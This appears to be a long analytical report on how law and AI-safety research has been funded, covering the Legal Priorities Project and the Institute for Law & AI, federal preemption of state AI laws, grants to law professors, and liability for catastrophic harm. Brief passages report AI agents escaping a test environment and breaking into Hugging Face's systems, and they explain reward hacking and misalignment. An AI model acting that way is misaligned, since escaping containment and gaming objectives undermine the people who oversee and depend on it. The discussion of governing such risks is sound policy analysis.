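On the donor's original estimate of the chance of legislation, the money does ten times as much good in licensing as in copyright. If the chance is 2.5 percent, the money does twice as much good in copyright, and at 5 percent the two are equal. Licensing is four times as important and five times as neglected, but a low enough estimate of the chance of legislation cancels that advantage. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance is nearer 2 percent or 10.

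### Who is neglecting the question?

The $4 million figure for licensing was invented, and a real one would be hard to find. A count of articles on AI licensing would leave out decades of scholarship on prior restraint, the constitutional doctrine that limits the government's power to stop speech before publication, though that scholarship may supply much of the answer. It would also leave out the work of lawyers at companies and government agencies, who seldom publish. The agenda's list of eight exceptions has the same weakness. A small literature on long-term AI risk doesn't mean that lawyers know little about dangerous technologies, and Winter complained that people overlook existing law.

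Defenders can answer that somebody still has to apply existing doctrine to AI, and that a crowded field can contain neglected topics. Condon and colleagues make the second point about climate law, where they identify tax as neglected. It's a good answer, but it requires counting the work on each question separately, and the five measures they propose are for whole fields.

Winter sometimes judged neglectedness only by what other people concerned with the long-term future were doing. In the interview, he leaned toward working on courts partly because everyone else in that group was already concentrating on legislatures. That makes sense as a way for allies to divide their work, but it leaves out the many litigators outside the movement who spend their careers trying to persuade judges.

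*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours version of the framework, argues that it gives neglectedness too much weight. A question may be neglected because capable people looked at it and gave up, which is one reason to be suspicious of this factor. But law professors choose their subjects largely by interest, so the neglect of a legal question is weak evidence that work on it is hopeless.

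### Tractability before a political opening

LPP's move from pandemics to AI resembles the invented example, because the ranking changed when an estimate of tractability rose. But the estimate rose after the openings had begun to appear. By then other lawyers can see them too, and the subject is already becoming less neglected. Condon and colleagues mention trade law, where courses, journals and expertise multiplied after the World Trade Organization was created in 1995, so a lawyer who waited for that event would have entered the field alongside many others.

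To get around the problem, they also suggest that a lawyer can work out a good proposal at any time, though they concede that passing a law depends on political will. LPP reasoned similarly in 2022, when it wanted methods for quickly assessing legal measures in political openings it could not foresee. This is a fair reason to work early, but it still requires a guess about politics, since most proposals written for an opening that never comes will go unused. Although tractability rarely varies more than a hundredfold, a twentyfold drop is enough to change the ranking in the example. A legal reform that no legislature will consider also comes close to the essay's exception for problems without a feasible plan of attack.

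Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that if one researcher doesn't solve a problem, somebody else often will later. In those cases, a donor should count only the benefit of having the answer sooner. So many lawyers work on copyright that funding a question there might bring the answer forward by only a few months. But a few months can matter a great deal if a court rules in the meantime, because later courts may have to follow the ruling.

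Some legal ideas can take decades to have an effect. The Unjournal's *Legal scholarship* gives the example of Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who set out a right to privacy in an 1890 article. Courts have cited it many times since, and in 1965 the Supreme Court recognized a right to marital privacy in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, which stopped states from banning contraception for married couples. Nobody in 1890 could have sensibly scored the tractability of work on a right to privacy. The article is also a famous success picked in hindsight, so a donor can learn little from it about the effect a law review article usually has.

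In 2025, The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, considered evaluating legal scholarship for its impact. According to its *Legal Scholarship Candidates*, it paused the plan until it had more operational capacity and a senior legal scholar to champion the work. It has since built a prototype that automatically finds and ranks legal work. LPP had also struggled to find senior scholars who shared its approach, so the difficulty doesn't seem limited to one organization.

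### Progress that comes in jumps

The formula works best when every extra dollar buys a little progress. In law, much of the progress comes at once, when a court decides a case or a legislature passes a bill. Suppose nobody can use the research on licensing until a full $500,000 study exists. The whole study is worth five points on the donor's original estimates. If the donor funds it through five grants of $100,000, the first four achieve nothing by themselves, and the fifth appears to be worth all five points.

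A donor who doesn't know which grant will complete the study can reasonably credit each grant with the average, one point. Bliss found that the lawyers he interviewed reasoned similarly, thinking in terms of a "portfolio" and judging the combined effort of many people. This works well enough with many small donors, but a single large funder can see whether it will pay for the entire study, so it should assess the study as a whole. Jumps in value also weaken the usual preference for neglected subjects, because the first $100,000 in an empty field may accomplish less than the same sum in a field that needs only one more good article to reach an answer.

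### What counts as important

The 400 points for licensing and 100 for copyright reflect a moral view. Someone who thinks artists have a right to control their work, or who cares mainly about people alive today, could accept the same facts and reverse the scores. As Bliss describes it, the agenda defends protecting future people chiefly on utilitarian grounds, by total well-being, though it also draws on other moral traditions. Many of the people he interviewed hesitated to accept utilitarianism fully, and some called themselves "2/3 utilitarian."

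Winter replies that setting priorities doesn't require longtermism. Scholars with other values can rank questions by those values, provided they say what they are. This is true of the formula, which accepts any measure of good, but it is less convincing for LPP's version, since Condon and colleagues make influence on the far future a separate test. Rights are also hard to express in points. A lawyer for a wrongly convicted prisoner does not usually think that the case's importance depends on how much total good it does, and a donor who gives the case a million points so that it ranks first is only expressing an existing belief as a number.

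### Very small probabilities

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary so widely that the choice of estimate alone can change the ranking. Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century, from all causes, at one in six. William MacAskill, another leading longtermist philosopher, suggests that it is probably below 1 percent. Bliss reports both and notes that such figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. If the 400 points for licensing came entirely from existential risk and were based on Ord's figure, using MacAskill's instead would reduce them to at most 24. Even with a 50 percent chance of legislation, an extra $100,000 would then do at most 0.06 points of good in licensing, compared with 0.1 in copyright.

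Longtermists often reply, correctly, that a risk of 1 or 10 percent isn't small and that people insure their houses against much less likely events. But a donor also needs to know how much one more piece of legal research would reduce the risk, and nobody can estimate that well. The Most Important Case Hypothesis makes this harder, because analysts who follow it concentrate on the cases with the least evidence.

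Some of the advocates Bliss interviewed gave a better answer, which was that many measures against extinction would also help prevent smaller, more likely catastrophes. A donor could then leave extinction out of the calculation and see whether licensing still ranks above copyright. The estimates would still be rough, but there have been enough industrial accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks to give an analyst some data to start from.

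## From future generations to AI: the Institute for Law & AI

In the spring of 2023 the Legal Priorities Project announced that it would make AI the center of its research, partly because it now expected AI capable of transforming society to arrive much sooner. Legal academics and policymakers had also begun to take AI seriously since the release of ChatGPT, though the project feared that some would legislate for powerful AI while ignoring misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers never intended. Researchers were starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety tests for new models and controls on computing power, which lawyers could help turn into rules.

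Meanwhile, LPP found lawyers and officials less receptive to openly longtermist work after FTX, whose grantmaking arm had paid for LPP's essay competition, collapsed in November 2022. It also believed that it had largely made the case for protecting future generations and that more research would bring diminishing returns. This last reason is the least convincing, because LPP's best evidence of success was its surveys, and plenty of legal work remained when no court had yet let people of the distant future sue. The shorter timelines explain the move better, since a lawyer who expects transformative AI within a decade or so can't wait fifty years for judges to develop a new constitutional doctrine.

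The same expectation led LPP toward US law, because an American company would probably build such a system if it came soon. LPP planned to study free speech, internet platforms' immunity for what their users post, and the major questions doctrine, under which a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. It would write more reports and primers for decision-makers, which take less time than journal articles, and do fewer surveys of law professors and other studies meant to attract academics to the field. It planned no major new projects on general legal protection for future generations, but continued its fellowships.

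LPP still used its old name in that announcement. By August 2024, the EA Forum's wiki page *Institute for Law and AI* listed "Legal Priorities Project" as a former name, so the name changed between those dates.

### The mission then and now

In 2020, LPP's founders chose four subjects to work on for the sake of the long-run future, and AI was only one of them. In its review of 2022, LPP still described its work as research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations." Today LawAI says that it promotes "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI." The word "longtermism" does not appear in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and "existential risk" appears only in a former fellow's biography. Winter writes in the report that decisions in the coming years may shape humanity's path "for decades to come," a much shorter period than he used to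 write about.

LawAI's account of its own history has changed too. On its website, LawAI says it explored several subjects, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and found little rigorous research on it. This account leaves out FTX and the cooler reception for longtermism. The 2023 announcement suggests that the staff changed both their views and their vocabulary, though an outsider can't easily tell how much each changed. The new wording isn't a disguise, because people can worry about an AI catastrophe without being longtermists.

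### LawAI's teams and money

LawAI has three research teams. US Law and Policy studies regulators' powers and procedures, computing power, and liability and insurance. EU Law studies the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act. Legal Frontiers develops ideas for problems that legislators have not yet taken up, chiefly the idea of law-following AI, or AI agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe has since left OpenAI and is LawAI's director of research. LawAI no longer lists anyone from an AI company on its board.

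LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025 and expects to grow by half in each of the next two years, to about 63. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 one year to 6,089 the next. Part of that rise came from a new winter program, but applications for the summer fellowship alone rose nearly eightfold. LPP had struggled to find lawyers who shared its priorities, and the turn to AI seems to have solved much of that problem, at least among younger lawyers.

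LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, 71 percent of it on staff. That is more than four times what LPP spent in 2022, and almost as much as the total grants over four years in the tax filings described earlier. Either its donors have become much more generous or the filings omit much of its income, such as gifts that individuals make directly. LawAI says its donations keep it independent of commercial and political influence. That may well be true, but readers can't check it because LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors without naming them.

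### Advising on the EU's rules

The AI Act sets out in fairly broad terms the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Winter gave legal advice to the European AI Office, which oversees these models, on the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. The Code appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. LawAI doesn't identify any changes to the chapter that resulted from Winter's advice, so his influence is hard to measure.

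In early 2026 LawAI and a program at the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law. European lawyers rely heavily on commentaries, which explain a statute article by article. This one began with Chapter V, the core of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Contributors note where each provision is clear and where it is ambiguous, give the strongest arguments for each reading, and are supposed to say if they prefer one. That openness matters because Winter, the general editor, also advised the AI Office on how companies should comply with the same provisions.

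LawAI's former researchers may have more influence than either document. Two of its research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025, and LawAI expected two more and a former summer fellow to follow in 2026. The office has a small budget and struggles to recruit experts, so five people with similar training could make a noticeable difference.

### Can Washington override state AI laws?

In the United States, federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but several states have. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Colorado's AI Act forbids algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring.

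In June 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, a period later reduced to five. LawAI argued that the proposal raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills in the Senate, and briefed congressional staff. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. LawAI says it had become a "go-to advisor" on the subject, though a vote that lopsided must have had many causes. Republicans tried again in November with the annual defense bill, according to *AI Federalism* (2025) by Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI who has written most of its work on preemption.

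President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that such an order instructs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law. Trump therefore directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue the states. To win, the task force has to show that a state law is already unlawful.

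The main argument available to it comes from the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that a state may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws unduly obstruct it.

A court applying the clause to the RAISE Act would first ask whether the Act discriminates against businesses from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors local economic interests. A law that burdened developers elsewhere but exempted those in New York would probably fail. But even people who want to strike down the state AI laws usually concede that the laws don't discriminate this way.

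They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that an even-handed law can also fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state, which benefited only Arizona's growers. The Court noted that this was not a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety rules. The RAISE Act is a safety law, but Andreessen Horowitz argues that it is unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment, that a large majority of New York's legislature disagreed, and that a federal court is unlikely to overrule them. He concludes that the RAISE Act and similar laws would probably survive.

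He is probably right, though the law is less settled than he suggests. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how far judges may still weigh burdens against benefits, so a state law that cost developers a lot and achieved little could be at some risk. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cited LawAI's reasoning in its criticism of the order.

Bullock thinks the order's threat to withhold federal money could affect the states more than the lawsuits could. Trump directed the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband grants, estimated at $21 billion or more, from states whose AI laws it considers "onerous." Congress set a formula for distributing the grants and gave no sign that AI laws should matter, which helps the states' legal case. But courts reviewing these grant decisions generally have to uphold them unless they find corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock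 doesn't predict the outcome. Even an unlawful threat might work on a small rural state that needs the money soon, whereas California can wait for a judge to rule.

Trump also wanted help from two regulators, but the legal grounds for their involvement look weak. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override state laws, but Congress gave it authority over telecommunications, not AI. The Federal Trade Commission was to argue that laws like Colorado's force companies to deceive consumers. Bullock points out that the Colorado law forbids only discrimination that is already unlawful, and that none of its requirements appears to make an AI system give a false answer.

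In 2026 Congress moved toward combining preemption with federal rules. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers of frontier models to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, and would protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also bar for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as eWeek reports in *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and would keep their generally applicable laws.

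These exceptions leave a lot for courts to decide. A duty to publish a safety policy might count as regulating either the development of a model or its release. "Generally applicable" is no clearer, and in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) expects that courts would take some years to settle what the phrase means for AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thinks its preemption, as written, would make it do more harm than good. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, expresses concern that people are fighting over preemption without agreeing on what the draft offers.

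Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' midterm gains, though she thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

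### Radical optionality

LawAI's objection to early preemption is part of a broader strategy that Winter and Bullock (2026) set out in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to spend the time preparing to regulate it well. The essay rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
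- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Most of the recommendations are about information and skills. Companies would publish some safety information and send more sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would later check whether the companies follow their own policies. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without fear of losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Officials would write security standards to protect models from theft, share information with close allies,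 and recruit a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models the rules cover, because agencies can update a definition faster. Congress would preempt a kind of state law only after deciding what federal policy should replace it, because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that a ban on state rules with nothing in their place might last for years.

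Winter and Bullock believe that these measures would hardly slow innovation. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but the rule probably wouldn't have been a serious burden on companies of that size.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. They argue that, given the stakes, governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, and that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth its cost. This goes too far, because the argument depends on how much good the measure does in the other 5 percent of cases, which they don't estimate. It would also justify a long list of expensive programs without giving a legislator any way to choose among them. But the practical proposals don't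 depend on this argument. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart gets, and a fairly cautious legislator could support a large increase.

Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government with more capacity might also abuse it. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They prefer measures such as safety testing, which help a government protect people without giving it much more power over them.

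A larger gap is that the essay doesn't say how to tell when the waiting should end. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads its US team, said at an event the following month that voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate. Both proposals fit the essay's program. But it's unclear whether an escape like this is also a reason to start restricting what companies may build and, if not, what would be.

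Another LawAI working paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggests that a legislature could pass a safety law now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In the paper's example, a ban on exporting models with certain risky capabilities would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify those models. The system would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each and could cost at most $10,000 per model. LawAI acknowledges that a Secretary who opposed the law could refuse to make the finding. Another problem is that a model could become dangerous well before compliance is cheap enough to trigger the law.

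Someone who thinks transformative AI is more than a decade away would drop most of the program. Winter and Bullock don't argue for their timeline, and they accept that their measures would mostly be redundant if progress stalled. Whistleblower protection and better security would still be useful for the models that companies already have.

People who are sure that advanced AI will be safe could reject the strategy because they see little reason to prepare, and people who are sure of disaster could reject it because they want a ban or strict licensing at once. Winter and Bullock tell supporters of a ban to back the essay's measures anyway, because a ban has no realistic chance of passing soon, while California and New York have already passed transparency laws. The advice is sensible unless these modest laws make stricter ones harder to pass, for instance by letting legislators claim that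 they have dealt with the problem.

A libertarian might deny that government oversight is inevitable and rely on existing law, the courts and industry standards. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market, but this argument holds only if AI is comparably dangerous. A libertarian who thinks AI is more like the internet can point out that Winter and Bullock regard the government's hands-off approach to the early internet as a relative success.

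The assumption that governments need years to prepare is the hardest to reject. The US and European governments already struggle to fill AI posts, partly because companies can pay many times more. If governments waited for clear evidence of danger before hiring experts, they would be competing with companies for the same people in an emergency.

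## Grants and networks that brought law professors to AI safety

LPP hired few senior academics, but donors could also fund AI research led by professors already at law schools. Open Philanthropy did this in May 2017, more than a year before LPP's founders thought of starting it, when it gave $1,536,222 to the UCLA School of Law. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold workshops on advanced AI.

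A law professor already has a salary and time to write, so the gift mainly paid for other people's time. It came to about $256,000 per fellow per year, which must have left a good deal for the workshops and the school's own costs. Such a fellowship can have a lasting effect on a young lawyer who wants a teaching job, because hiring committees read the articles fellows write during it.

### The later grants

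Open Philanthropy's other grants for law and AI ranged from the cost of one course to that of a whole laboratory.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew University, Governance of AI Lab (2025) | $2,725,000 | Support for the lab |
| UCLA School of Law (2017) | $1,536,222 | Fellows, research and meetings |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy (2024) | $846,265 | Operating costs and field-building |
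| LPP | $170,000 | General support |
| LPP (2023) | $75,000 | Summer research fellowship in law and AI |
| LPP (2023) | $34,000 | Research on litigation in South Asia |
| University of Pavia (2023) | $23,245 | One course on law, ethics and AI |
| Touro University | $19,783 | One professor's research on AI governance |

The three largest grants total $5.1 million, about eighteen times the $279,000 that went to LPP. LPP had Ben Delo and other backers, while a law school had few other funders to ask for a fellowship on advanced AI, so the gap doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy preferred universities. Laboratories also cost more than legal writing, because testing AI systems requires engineers and computing power. Noam Kolt, who leads the laboratory at Hebrew University, holds posts in both law and computer science.

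Only the $75,000 grant matches the amount LPP's tax filings list from Good Ventures, so the other two probably reached LPP by another route. The smallest of the three, dated February 2023 in Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project — Litigation Research*, paid for a study of lawsuits that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety.

When Open Philanthropy announced general support for LPP, it wrote of reducing existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats. But it said the UCLA gift was for "governance and policy issues related to advanced artificial intelligence," a purpose a dean could support without having any view about human extinction. UCLA's staff reviewed that description before Open Philanthropy published it.

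Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy AI Law Field Building* describes the institute as an academic field-building organization, meaning that it tries to create a community of scholars around a subject. Its fellows work with professors who are already in that community. According to Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, one fellow is working with Kolt on a test of whether AI agents obey securities, bankruptcy and insider trading rules, and another, an economist, is working with Gabriel Weil of Touro University on companies that can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. Kolt's lab and Weil have also received grants directly from Open Philanthropy, which means much of this money has gone to the same few professors and the people around them.

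### A workshop in San Francisco

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI risks. They included experts in constitutional, contract and administrative law, philosophers, and people from technical fields. They discussed how law and legal scholarship could help with risks to society as a whole, and drafted a list of research questions.

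Law professors Yonathan Arbel of Alabama, Peter Salib of Houston and Kevin Frazier, then at St. Thomas University in Florida, wanted to follow this up with a symposium at a leading law review. A symposium is a set of articles on one subject, usually with a conference for the authors. It suits a new field because the student editors need to be persuaded only once that the subject deserves space. Manifund's *Funding a Consortium of Legal Scholars and Academics Doing AI Safety* describes the plan. The professors would approach editorial boards they knew, and a grant would cover the authors' flights and hotels, making it easier for a journal to accept. If no leading journal accepted, they could spend the money on something else, such as a prize competition, provided it reduced existential risk by making AI safety more prominent in law.

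Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, recommended the grant from a budget that Manifund, a charity funding platform, let him direct. He thought a symposium would "greatly increase AI safety's prestige within legal academia." He declared no conflict of interest, although the group had apparently formed at his center's workshop. Manifund then told Salib it couldn't pay because a rush of year-end grants had used up the money.

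The professors carried on without it. The Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), which Salib co-directs, existed by March 2024 and gave scholars a place to present drafts and exchange ideas. The Center for AI Safety offered legal scholars computing power and other technical help, with Salib as the contact.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, provided at least part of CLAIR's funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $134,000 from him for CLAIR's general support. The fund asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good each applicant would do with additional money. Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, software calculates the grants, and he can adjust the result.

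Twelve evaluators took part in 2024, six on a main panel, three on a "freedom" panel and three on a "fairness" panel. The main panel recommended $62,000 for CLAIR and the freedom panel $52,000, and a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates added $20,000. The fairness panel recommended nothing for CLAIR or for most of the other organizations on the list, but it did recommend $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown University. The panels' different recommendations are a small sign that people who agree on the need for AI rules can disagree about which research on them deserves money.

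Law was a minor part of Tallinn's giving. CLAIR and two other legal groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Legal Safety Lab, received about 2.3 percent of the money recommended in 2024. In the 2025 round, the latter two received about 0.7 percent, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The announcement does not list CLAIR, but it omits some of the fund's recommendations.

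The organizations in this network share people as well as donors. Peter Salib's profile at Forethought, a research group concerned with advanced AI, lists him as a visiting scholar there, a visiting senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an adviser to the Center for AI Safety and a contributing editor at Lawfare, a website on law and national security. This overlap makes it easy for a newcomer to meet everyone, but it also means that several endorsements of an idea may come from one small circle. The circle has since widened somewhat. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* records a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge in August 2025, supported by a university research center and a British government agency.

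### The agenda of March 2024

Lawfare published the research questions as *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). Arbel, Salib, Frazier and Kolt wrote it with Ryan Copus, Alan Rozenshtein, Chinmayi Sharma and Matthew Tokson. Lawfare was a convenient place to publish because Rozenshtein and Frazier are among its senior editors.

The article begins with three propositions on which the workshop had agreed:

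- AI will have significant effects across society, though people disagree about their nature and timing.
- Advanced AI could cause large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom," for example through bioterrorism, cyberattacks or mass surveillance.
- Lawyers have a distinctive part to play in reducing these risks.

Law professors who see AI safety as a job for engineers need some persuading of the last point. Arbel and colleagues argue that lawyers already know the central difficulty, making an AI system do what people want, as a principal-agent problem. In such a problem, a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ from its own and whom it can't watch all the time, as a company's shareholders rely on its chief executive. Much of company and contract law exists to deal with this.

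The article does not mention existential risk or future generations, but the Manifund proposal required any substitute for the symposium to aim at reducing existential risk. The three shared propositions are therefore much easier to accept than longtermism. A scholar who cares only about people alive today, or who fears mass surveillance more than extinction, could accept all three.

The agenda has 64 questions. Ten are general, such as whether regulators should focus on research, on the companies that build models or on particular uses, and whether training a frontier model should require a license. The other 54 are grouped into eleven fields, including constitutional and administrative law (nine questions), national security (eight) and environmental law (two). A tax professor who knows nothing about machine learning can therefore start with how to tax AI companies so that they develop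 the technology at a desirable pace. The agenda has almost nothing on discrimination or consumer privacy.

LPP began its 2021 agenda by asking which subjects mattered most, but Arbel and colleagues don't rank their questions, which they describe as the preliminary view of a small group at a single meeting. Leaving the questions unranked is probably better for recruiting professors, who can keep their specialties and don't have to accept anyone's theory of what is important. It gives less help to a donor who has to choose among 64 projects.

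One antitrust question is whether AI companies may agree to pause development. Suppose three companies each think the next model is too dangerous to train this year, but none will stop while its rivals continue. An agreement would solve the problem, but the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly hold back a product look much like a cartel. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defense that rests on competition itself being harmful. The AI companies could reply that a common safety standard improves their products and that they still compete on everything else. That defense might work for an agreement on testing, but it is weak for an agreement to pause development. Congress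 could settle the matter by passing an exemption.

If the government ordered an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, the Constitution might require it to compensate the company. The Fifth Amendment requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that destroys all the economic value of land usually counts as a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. But the Court also said that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. That favors the government if it only orders the company to switch the model off. The company would have a stronger claim if officials seized the model for their own use. In an emergency, an official who fears a billion-dollar claim may hesitate to order a shutdown.

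In private law, Arbel and colleagues ask what theories of incomplete contracts can teach AI developers. No contract covers every situation, so a builder who earns a bonus for finishing early may neglect the wiring. Similarly, an AI system trained to raise a measurable score may find a way to do so without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Courts deal with gaps in contracts partly by implying a duty of good faith. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI, because a builder usually knows what the customer wanted and has reason to fear a lawsuit.

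### Did the money change their subjects?

The eight came from fairly ordinary legal fields. Tokson wrote about the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, and about internet law. Copus taught civil procedure and studied algorithms in law, Sharma worked on cybersecurity and online platforms, and Rozenshtein had advised the Justice Department on national security. Frazier taught constitutional law, administrative law and civil procedure at St. Thomas and did research with LawAI, according to Fifth Circuit's *Kevin Frazier*. Most list technology among their interests, but these biographies date from after the workshop, so they don't establish what interested each of them before it.

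Arbel's publications are better evidence. The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* lists his 2022 article *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, on technology that helps people read contracts, so he was writing about AI before the workshop and before ChatGPT. Afterwards he wrote *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* with Tokson and Albert Lin, on how to regulate AI as a whole. He stayed in the same field but moved from the effects of AI on contract law to the dangers of AI itself.

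Weil made a sharper change of direction. He has a degree in environmental law and worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*. He now studies how liability could reduce catastrophic AI risk. But Open Philanthropy's *Touro College University System AI Governance Legal Research* records only $19,783 for his work. By the figures Harrison and Mashburn use, a law professor's research time costs about $40,000 a year, so the grant would cover roughly six months. That is unlikely to have changed his career by itself. Climate policy also deals with people who profit from an activity while others bear the risk, so moving to AI was a smaller change than it looks. His fellowship at LawAI may have mattered more than the grant because it gave him colleagues working on the same subject.

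Several facts suggest that law professors' interest came before the funding. In early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Matthew Sag of Emory and Charlotte Tschider of Loyola Chicago founded what became an annual meeting on legal scholarship about AI (Sag, *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence*). The Manifund proposal attributes legal academics' interest in AI safety to the movement toward AI legislation. The eight also published their agenda after the symposium grant had fallen through and months before Tallinn's evaluators recommended anything for CLAIR, so neither grant can have paid for it. But the workshop took place at a donor-funded nonprofit, and without it these scholars might have continued to write about AI separately, each within an existing specialty.

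Open Philanthropy invited applications for courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking, and gave Federico Faroldi €22,000 to develop one at Pavia called "Law, Ethics, and AI: Alignment and Normative Risk," according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Pavia — Law, Ethics, and AI Course Development*. This is the clearest case of a donor creating demand for a subject, though Faroldi may have applied because he already cared about it.

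On this evidence, the money probably did more to lead scholars who already studied AI to work on catastrophic harm than to bring in professors who had no interest in AI. It may well have affected the fellows at UCLA and Vista more, because they had published less and needed the salary. A good test would compare the fellows' later articles with those of applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship.

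## Liability for catastrophic harm

Gabriel Weil, the Touro University professor who moved from climate policy to AI, wants to rely heavily on tort law to prevent an AI catastrophe. Tort law lets people sue over injuries that do not come from a broken contract. It compensates victims, and it also gives anyone who expects to pay for an accident a reason to prevent it.

Most tort suits allege negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution and thereby caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A plaintiff who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which make up for the loss. Courts can add punitive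 damages, but they generally do so only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness.

### Why ordinary lawsuits deter catastrophe badly

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil considered a new model with a 50 percent chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the developer's expected earnings of $50 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 million, so it would go ahead with the model.

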